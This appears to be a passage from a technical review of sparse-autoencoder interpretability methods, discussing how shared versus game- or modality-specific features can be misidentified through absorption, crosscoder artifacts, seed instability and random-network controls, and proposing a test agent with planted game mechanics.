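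An SAE trained on several games could likewise make a shared feature look private to one game. If a constant pattern for the driving game slightly raises the reading for "contact is near", the feature may pass its cutoff and fire only in that game. Before calling such a feature private, researchers should check its readings before the cutoff is applied, with each game's average subtracted.

### One shared feature or two aligned ones

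Features for different modalities can still work together. CLIP judges how well an image and a caption match by taking the dot product of their embeddings. If an SAE approximates the image embedding as ∑ᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ and the caption embedding as ∑ⱼ *z*′ⱼ*d*ⱼ, the match is approximately

∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *z*ᵢ *z*′ⱼ (*d*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ)

An image feature *i* and a text feature *j* therefore raise the match if they are active together and their directions are similar. Papadimitriou and colleagues define a bridge score for each pair of features as

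*B*ᵢⱼ = E[*z*ᵢ *z*′ⱼ] (*d*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ)

with the average taken over images and their own captions. By the formula above, this is the pair's average contribution to the match. In one of their examples, a visual feature for surfboards has high scores with a whole group of text features for related descriptions.

Two features with unrelated meanings can have a high score if both are active on most inputs, because they will often be active together by chance. Subtracting the score for images paired with the wrong captions would correct for this. Papadimitriou and colleagues' main experiments include no interventions, so they do not show how the match would change if one of the features were missing.

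The difference between one feature that fires for both inputs and two features that each fire for one depends partly on the angle between the two features' directions. If both directions have length one, moving the activations by 1 along the first changes their projection onto the second by the cosine similarity of the two directions.

| What the SAE finds | Cosine similarity | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
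| One feature, active on images and text | Not applicable | Shared functional feature, if it has the same effect for both |
| An image feature and a text feature for the same thing | Near 1 | Probably one shared direction that the SAE has listed twice |
| An image feature and a text feature for the same thing | Around 0.5 | Partly shared |
| An image feature and a text feature for the same thing | Near 0 | Parallel copies |

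CLIP's training discourages the last case, at least in the final embedding. It rewards aligned directions, because perpendicular copies would add nothing to the match between an image and its caption. A game agent is not rewarded for giving similar activations to a paddle frame and a driving frame. Its copies could stay perpendicular without lowering its scores, like the square features in Chawla and colleagues' network that learned Othello in two sets of symbols.

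### Multimodal models with common layers

CLIP's two encoders have separate weights and share only an embedding space, whereas a multi-environment agent passes every game through the same layers. Models such as Qwen2.5-VL are closer to such an agent because they process images and text together in one language model. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs at several layers of Qwen2.5-VL, each on both kinds of input.

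Some features were active on both images and text, but their activity on images was often hard to interpret. A feature for a park bench, for example, could also be active on the grass around it. On a measure of how consistently a feature responds to one concept, an ordinary SAE at layer 15 scored 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images.

Liao and colleagues therefore divided each image into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches. During training, they penalised features that spread over several regions and encouraged the patches within a region to activate the same few features. To evaluate the features, they had one model describe the parts of images that activated each feature. A second model summarised these descriptions, separately summarised the text that activated the feature, and decided whether the two summaries agreed. At layer 5, the share of features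 with matching summaries rose by 4.3 percent.

The penalties applied only to images, and Qwen2.5-VL itself did not change. So the number of features that seem to mean the same thing in both modalities depends partly on how researchers train the SAE, as the share of memorised features did in robot policies. The judging procedure may also be biased towards agreement, because it prioritises example images in which the feature's activity fits one of the regions. It does not test whether the feature has the same effect on the model's output in both modalities.

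Olson and colleagues looked for shared features in LLaVA, another model that passes images and text through one language model. They asked it to define something, such as a clock, and separately to describe a picture of the same thing without giving its name. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the same SAE features were among the most active in both cases. They describe this evidence as qualitative. They also took the activations from the model's responses, so the overlap may come partly from the model writing about clocks both times. Comparing the activations on the image patches with those on the word "clock" in the question would avoid this problem.

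### What interventions have tested

A few studies have changed features in one modality and measured the effect in the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) found that changing SAE features in CLIP's image encoder steered LLaVA's text output, without any change to the language model. The language model must therefore use these visual features to generate text.

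Olson and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts, and amplified single features during generation. This changed the pictures in recognisable ways, such as adding sunglasses or making a person look elderly. They then used CLIP to measure how well the steered pictures matched the prompts. The average similarity was 0.216 for the original prompt and 0.228 when the name of the feature's attribute was added to it. The difference is small but statistically reliable. A comparison with unsteered pictures would make the result more convincing, since adding the attribute's name might raise their similarity too.

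Both experiments show that a feature from one modality can affect output in the other. Neither shows a shared functional feature, because each changed an encoder that receives only one kind of input. The missing test would remove a "clock" feature from the common layers of a model like Qwen2.5-VL. If the feature is shared, the model should get worse at answering the same questions about a pictured clock and a clock described in words, but not at answering questions about other objects.

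### From seeing to acting

A game agent also processes images, so it may well share visual features across games, such as edges, moving objects or the position of its own character. An agent built on a pretrained vision-language model, like the robot policies described earlier, could have many of these features before it plays any games. Finding them in several games would show that the agent processes the games' images similarly, but not that it chooses actions similarly.

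The networks in these experiments learned to name pictures, match them with captions or continue text about them. This training did little to encourage them to group things by what happens when an agent touches them. Olson and colleagues found DINOv2 features for broader groups such as whales, woodwind instruments and warships, whose members look alike or belong to one kind. The truck in the driving game and the wall in the maze don't look alike or belong to one kind. The only reason to group them is that the agent has to avoid both, which it would have to learn from rewards or from demonstrations of play.

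An agent can also learn separate features for games that look alike if their rewards differ. Four small games would separate the effects of appearance and reward. The obstacle is a red square in two of them and a blue circle in the other two, and for each shape, touching it loses points in one game and earns points in the other. A single agent would learn all four, with a mark on the screen showing which rule applies. Its visual features should respond to the obstacle's shape under either rule, while a decision feature for "avoid this" should be active whenever contact loses points, for either shape. Steering should further distinguish the two kinds of feature. Amplifying the feature for red squares when no obstacle is on screen should make the agent retreat in one game and advance in another, while amplifying the "avoid" feature should make it retreat in all four. Even if the agent had a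 separate "avoid" feature for each shape, it could still share visual features between games that look the same.

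## Tests of the feature-finding tools

A researcher has to find an "avoid" feature before steering it in four games, and the tools for finding features make errors. They can make a shared feature seem to belong to one environment (false privacy), or make a feature seem to do the same job across environments when it does not (false sharing). Most tests of these tools use language and image models, but the causes of the errors should also apply to game agents.

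### One contact feature becomes three

A larger SAE dictionary tends to split a general feature into specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B had separate features for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and tokens starting with a capital "L". This splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts. In a multi-game agent, though, each part might be active in only one game, so a shared feature would look like several environment-specific ones.

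Absorption is harder to notice. A feature in another of the Gemma SAEs is active on most words that start with "s", but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction includes a small "starts with S" component. This component is about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so the two features contribute similar amounts of "starts with S". Removing the "short" feature weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

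An example with the invented agent shows how the sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose contact adds a direction *n* to the activations in all three games, plus a direction for the particular object: *b* for the ball, *t* for the truck or *w* for the wall. All four directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The activations just before contact are *n* + *b* in the paddle game, *n* + *t* in the driving game and *n* + *w* in the maze. Two dictionaries can rebuild these activations perfectly.

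| Dictionary | Active on a contact frame | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, *b*, *t*, *w* | *n* at strength 1 and one object feature at strength 1 | 2 |
| (*n* + *b*)/√2, (*n* + *t*)/√2, (*n* + *w*)/√2 | One merged feature at strength √2 | 1.41 |

The merged dictionary has a lower loss, so training favours it, and each of its features is active in only one game. An SAE with room for one contact feature would do best with the direction (3*n* + *b* + *t* + *w*)/√12, which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with *n* and is active in all three games. For the same agent, a researcher would therefore report one shared contact feature with the small SAE and three private ones with the larger SAE.

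The result could be even more misleading if the maze had no separate wall direction. The dictionary with the lowest loss would then contain *n*, (*n* + *b*)/√2 and (*n* + *t*)/√2. It would still include the general contact feature, *n*, but that feature would be active only in the maze, so it would look specific to the maze.

Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in a toy experiment with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present, and the specific one represented the general feature's direction instead. In real models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes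 only cases where a single absorbing feature has a much larger effect than any other.

Ablation does not expose the error. Removing (*n* + *b*)/√2 in the paddle game takes away both the common and the private part, and only paddle play suffers, as it would with parallel copies. Steering in a different game can distinguish merged features from parallel copies. Adding the merged driving feature at strength √2 in the maze adds *n* + *t*, so the figure should stop. If the agent had true parallel copies, the driving feature would contain nothing that the maze computation uses. Cosine similarity also differs, at 0.5 for two merged features and 0 for perpendicular copies.

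Absorption is one reason a feature can fail to fire on relevant inputs. Tian and colleagues measured such failures, whatever their cause, by testing each feature on new texts written to resemble its known examples. Human judges saw 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature and rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent for a control group of texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than the generated texts.

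Average sensitivity fell as the dictionary grew in all seven types of SAE compared. In the largest SAEs, with about a million features, 79 percent of the features were excluded, mostly because they were too rare or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples, so the averages may describe the simpler features. If a feature fails to fire mainly in one game, it will wrongly appear environment-specific. Missed firings are easier to check for in a simulator than in text, because a researcher can replay the same near-collision with another background, speed or starting position and see whether the feature is still active.

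### Exclusive features in a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two sets of activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the original Gemma 2 2B with the version trained to chat. Both models read the same text *x*. Feature *j* has one strength *f*ⱼ(*x*) for both models but a separate direction for each:

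*ĥ*ᵇᵃˢᵉ = ∑ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ + *c*ᵇᵃˢᵉ

*ĥ*ᶜʰᵃᵗ = ∑ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ + *c*ᶜʰᵃᵗ

If the base direction has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and earlier work treated such a feature as new in the chat model. The usual score is

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖*d*ᶜʰᵃᵗ‖ − ‖*d*ᵇᵃˢᵉ‖) / max(‖*d*ᶜʰᵃᵗ‖, ‖*d*ᵇᵃˢᵉ‖))

Minder and colleagues score each feature by its relative size in two models. The score is 0.5 for a feature of equal size in both and 1 for one that exists only in the chat model. They label features that score above 0.9 "chat-only".

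The original training penalty for feature *j*, λ*f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖*d*ⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ‖), can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model in two ways. One is by shrinking the feature's learned contribution to each model. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its true contribution has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For a true length *a*, the learned length *m* minimises (*a* − *m*)² + λ*m*, so it is *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the learned lengths are 0.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The score rises from 0.8 to 1, so the feature appears exclusive to the chat model even though both models have it.

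The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder lists a common feature twice. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same whether the crosscoder uses one feature with two directions or two features with one direction each. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such features, one labelled chat-only and the other base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

To catch both errors, they found the scale at which each chat-only feature best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the scale that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Most of the 3,176 features that the original kind of crosscoder labelled chat-only failed the check.

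A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and has no penalty on length. Training then discourages listing a shared feature twice, because the duplicate takes up a second place. Minder and colleagues confirmed the labels by adding features to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the original penalty, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest.

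A crosscoder needs two sets of activations from the same inputs. It would therefore be better suited to comparing the three-game agent with an agent trained only to drive, since both can receive the same driving frames. Comparing two games within one agent would again depend on how well the researcher matched their frames. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to fire in new situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

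### Features that depend on the random seed

Even two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

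By this measure, the SAEs shared 42 percent of their features in the small language model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, and 30 percent in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not appear in another SAE.

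Because of this instability, a researcher who trained one SAE on driving frames and another on maze frames, then matched their features, would wrongly count many features as private to one game. An overlap of 30 percent might suggest that 70 percent of the agent's features are private, but two SAEs trained on the same driving frames with different seeds could easily overlap by no more than that. The researcher therefore also needs to measure the overlap between seeds within each game and use it as the upper limit for the overlap between games.

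The instability varies among SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs that were smaller, were trained for longer, or used the ordinary ReLU and sparsity penalty. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable features carried little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and lay in small subspaces that did recur from seed to seed. The SAEs may therefore be finding different directions within the same subspaces. If so, comparing whole subspaces between games would be fairer than matching single features.

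The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

| Activations used | Features matched, BatchTopK SAE | Features matched, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual features are reproducible. If one game supplies only a few percent of the frames, its features will probably be among the least reliable, and a feature it shares with other games may go unnoticed there.

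The way researchers select data can also introduce bias. Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing activations that were as far apart as possible instead of at random. At the smallest size, this raised the average length of the chosen activations by 29 percent. The features usually became easier to describe, but reconstruction got worse. In a multi-game agent, the same method would favour whichever game produced the largest activations.

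### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. Li removed a feature from an image network and recorded the change in the network's output, δ₁, then did the same with its match from another SAE to get δ₂. The pair passed if

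∑‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ∑‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25

summed over 500 images. In other words, the difference between the two effects could be at most half the size of the first effect.

| Image network and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that passed | Close matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

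The last column counts pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7, the standard that Paulo and Belrose used. In these networks, every pair that passed the test met this standard, but about two fifths of the pairs that met it in DINOv2's sixth layer failed the test. A study that matched features between games by direction alone would count pairs like these as shared, which is false sharing. No pairs passed when Li matched features with an SAE whose directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

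A cheaper check predicted nearly all the results without running the later layers. It compares what the two features add to the activations, and the relative error is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

where *c* is the cosine similarity of the directions, *ρ* measures how well the two patterns of activity agree, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with *c* = 0.98 and *r* = 1 but *ρ* = 0.5 have an error of 1.02, far above the limit of 0.25, despite their nearly identical directions. The check was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each row of the table. One of its errors persisted on new images, with an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, so the later layers can still separate two features that look interchangeable.

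Li's test would work for a game agent with one change. The researcher would take a contact feature from an SAE trained on driving frames and its match from an SAE trained on maze frames. They would remove each feature separately on the same driving frames and compare the effects, then repeat the test on maze frames. If the effects agree in both games, the two SAEs have found the same feature.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

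The best-known source of false sharing is that an SAE can produce meaningful-looking features from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They trained SAEs on these randomized models and had a language model describe each feature from examples, then use the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature.

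Scores for random and trained networks were often similar, and they overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a separate control, in which Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. They suggest that text already has a sparse structure, in which each word is rare and meaningful, and that a random network preserves or even strengthens this structure.

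The same could happen with games. A network with random weights still responds differently to bright and dark frames, and to sprites in different corners. An SAE could turn such a response into a feature that is active in all three games and easy to describe, even though the network has not learned to play any of them.

Some evidence suggests that the tools can tell trained networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues discuss part of it. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Screen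 games probably fall in between. A random network may preserve information about objects such as balls and trucks fairly well, but "contact is near" depends on the relation between two objects, so it is less likely to appear without training.

The features of random networks were also simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, this number grew in later layers, while in random networks most features responded to only one or a few words even in later layers. Their result is therefore a reason not to rely on description scores, but SAEs may still find learned features in trained networks. For a game agent, the equivalent measure would be how many visually different situations activate a feature.

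*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a complementary control, which keeps the trained model but fixes part of the SAE at random values. In one version, the feature directions stay at their random initial values. If such an SAE yields as many "shared" features as an ordinary one, the count does not reflect what the ordinary SAE learned.

### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

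Researchers usually test whether a feature is meaningful by intervening on it, but interventions can also make a feature look shared between environments when it is not. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on behaviour, because the search can combine two unrelated directions.

Suppose the activation along direction *c* rises from 0 to 1 before contact, but later layers ignore it. Activation along direction *q* makes the agent stop, but it stays at 0 in ordinary play, so *q* is a dormant pathway. Both directions have length one and are perpendicular. A researcher copies the component along *v* = (*c* + *q*)/√2 from a contact frame into a clear frame. This component is 1/√2 on the contact frame, so the edit adds *v*/√2 = (*c* + *q*)/2, and the *q* part makes the agent stop. The researcher concludes that *v* carries the warning of contact,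 although something else normally makes the agent stop.

Removing *v* does not reveal the mistake. On a contact frame, subtracting the component along *v* halves *c* and moves *q* from 0 to −0.5, a value it never has in ordinary play. This may stop the agent from braking. On clear frames, *c* and *q* are both 0, so the removal changes nothing. The false direction therefore seems both necessary and sufficient, and it will seem so in all three games if *c* also rises before contact in the other two.

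To check for this, the researcher can split *v* into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then test whether the first part follows contact by itself during normal play. In the example, that part is *q*, which never changes, so *v* fails. Having a part with no effect isn't enough reason to reject a direction, since a real feature may well have one. Directions chosen without looking at their effect, such as those from an SAE or a probe, are less likely to have this problem than directions found by searching for a large effect.

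### A test with planted mechanics

All these errors are easier to measure when the researcher knows which mechanics the environments share. The researcher could therefore build three simple games and train one agent with a memory on all of them.

Each game would contain the same hidden countdown. It starts when the agent touches a marked object, and the agent loses points unless it is standing still when the countdown ends. The object's appearance and the button that stops the agent differ between games. Each game would also have its own mechanic: wind that bends the ball's path, ice that reverses the car's steering, and a key that opens doors in the maze. The border of the screen would flash occasionally in all three games, but the flash would signal something only in the driving game, where it warns of ice.

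The mechanics have to vary independently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, an SAE's training objective cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. The number of steps in the countdown, shown by dots on the object, should therefore vary so that "little time left" does not always coincide with "a long time since the touch". The border should also sometimes flash while a countdown is running and sometimes not.

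The procedure would have five steps:

1. Train several copies of the three-game agent from different seeds. Train three further agents on one game each, and make an untrained copy with random weights of the same overall size.
2. Record equal numbers of frames and equal numbers of countdowns from each game, and subtract each game's average activations.
3. Train SAEs of at least three sizes, with five seeds each, on the combined recordings.
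4. Remove and amplify each candidate feature in every game, and compare the effects with those of random features that are active equally often.
5. Repeat the fourth step with directions from linear probes, which do not depend on any dictionary.

The untrained copy shows how many features would seem to follow the countdown by chance. The single-game agents test the design of the games. An agent trained only to drive has never seen the maze's marked object, so if its countdown feature activates on maze frames, the two games' objects look too similar.

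Before looking for the agent's own features, the researcher should measure the tools' error rates. To do this, the researcher could add artificial signals that track the countdown to the recorded activations. One set of recordings would use the same random direction for all three games, and another would use three perpendicular directions, one per game. Repeating this with many random directions would show how often the SAEs split a shared signal into game-specific ones and how often they merge game-specific signals into one. It would test only whether the tools find the right directions, since no later layer has learned to use the artificial signals.

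The results below would then establish the five outcomes.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Shared functional feature | One direction follows the countdown in all three games, either as a single feature in most of the SAEs or as the common part of several split features. Removing it makes the agent miss its stop in every game but does not affect wind, ice or keys. Adding it makes the agent stop early in every game. |
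| Private feature | A feature is active only around ice. Removing it harms steering on ice and nothing else, and it stays inactive when the researcher puts ice in the maze. |
| Superficially shared feature | A feature is active whenever the border flashes, in all three games. Removing it makes the agent slower to prepare for ice and changes nothing in the other two games. |
| Parallel copies | Three nearly perpendicular directions follow the countdown, one per game, at every dictionary size. Removing one spoils the stop in its own game, and adding it in another game has no effect. |
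| Reused direction | One direction follows ice in the driving game and the key in the maze. Removing it harms steering on ice in one and opening doors in the other. |

Splitting is the main threat to a finding of parallel copies, so that row requires the same result at every size and no effect when the researcher adds one game's direction in another. In the row for private features, if the ice feature becomes active in the icy maze, it detects ice wherever ice appears and seemed private only because the original maze had none. The researcher could then train the agent a little further on the icy maze to see whether it uses the same feature there or learns a new one.

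The separate copies of the agent may also differ. If three of five have one countdown feature for all games and the other two have a separate one for each game, then whether the feature is shared depends on the training run as well as on the games.
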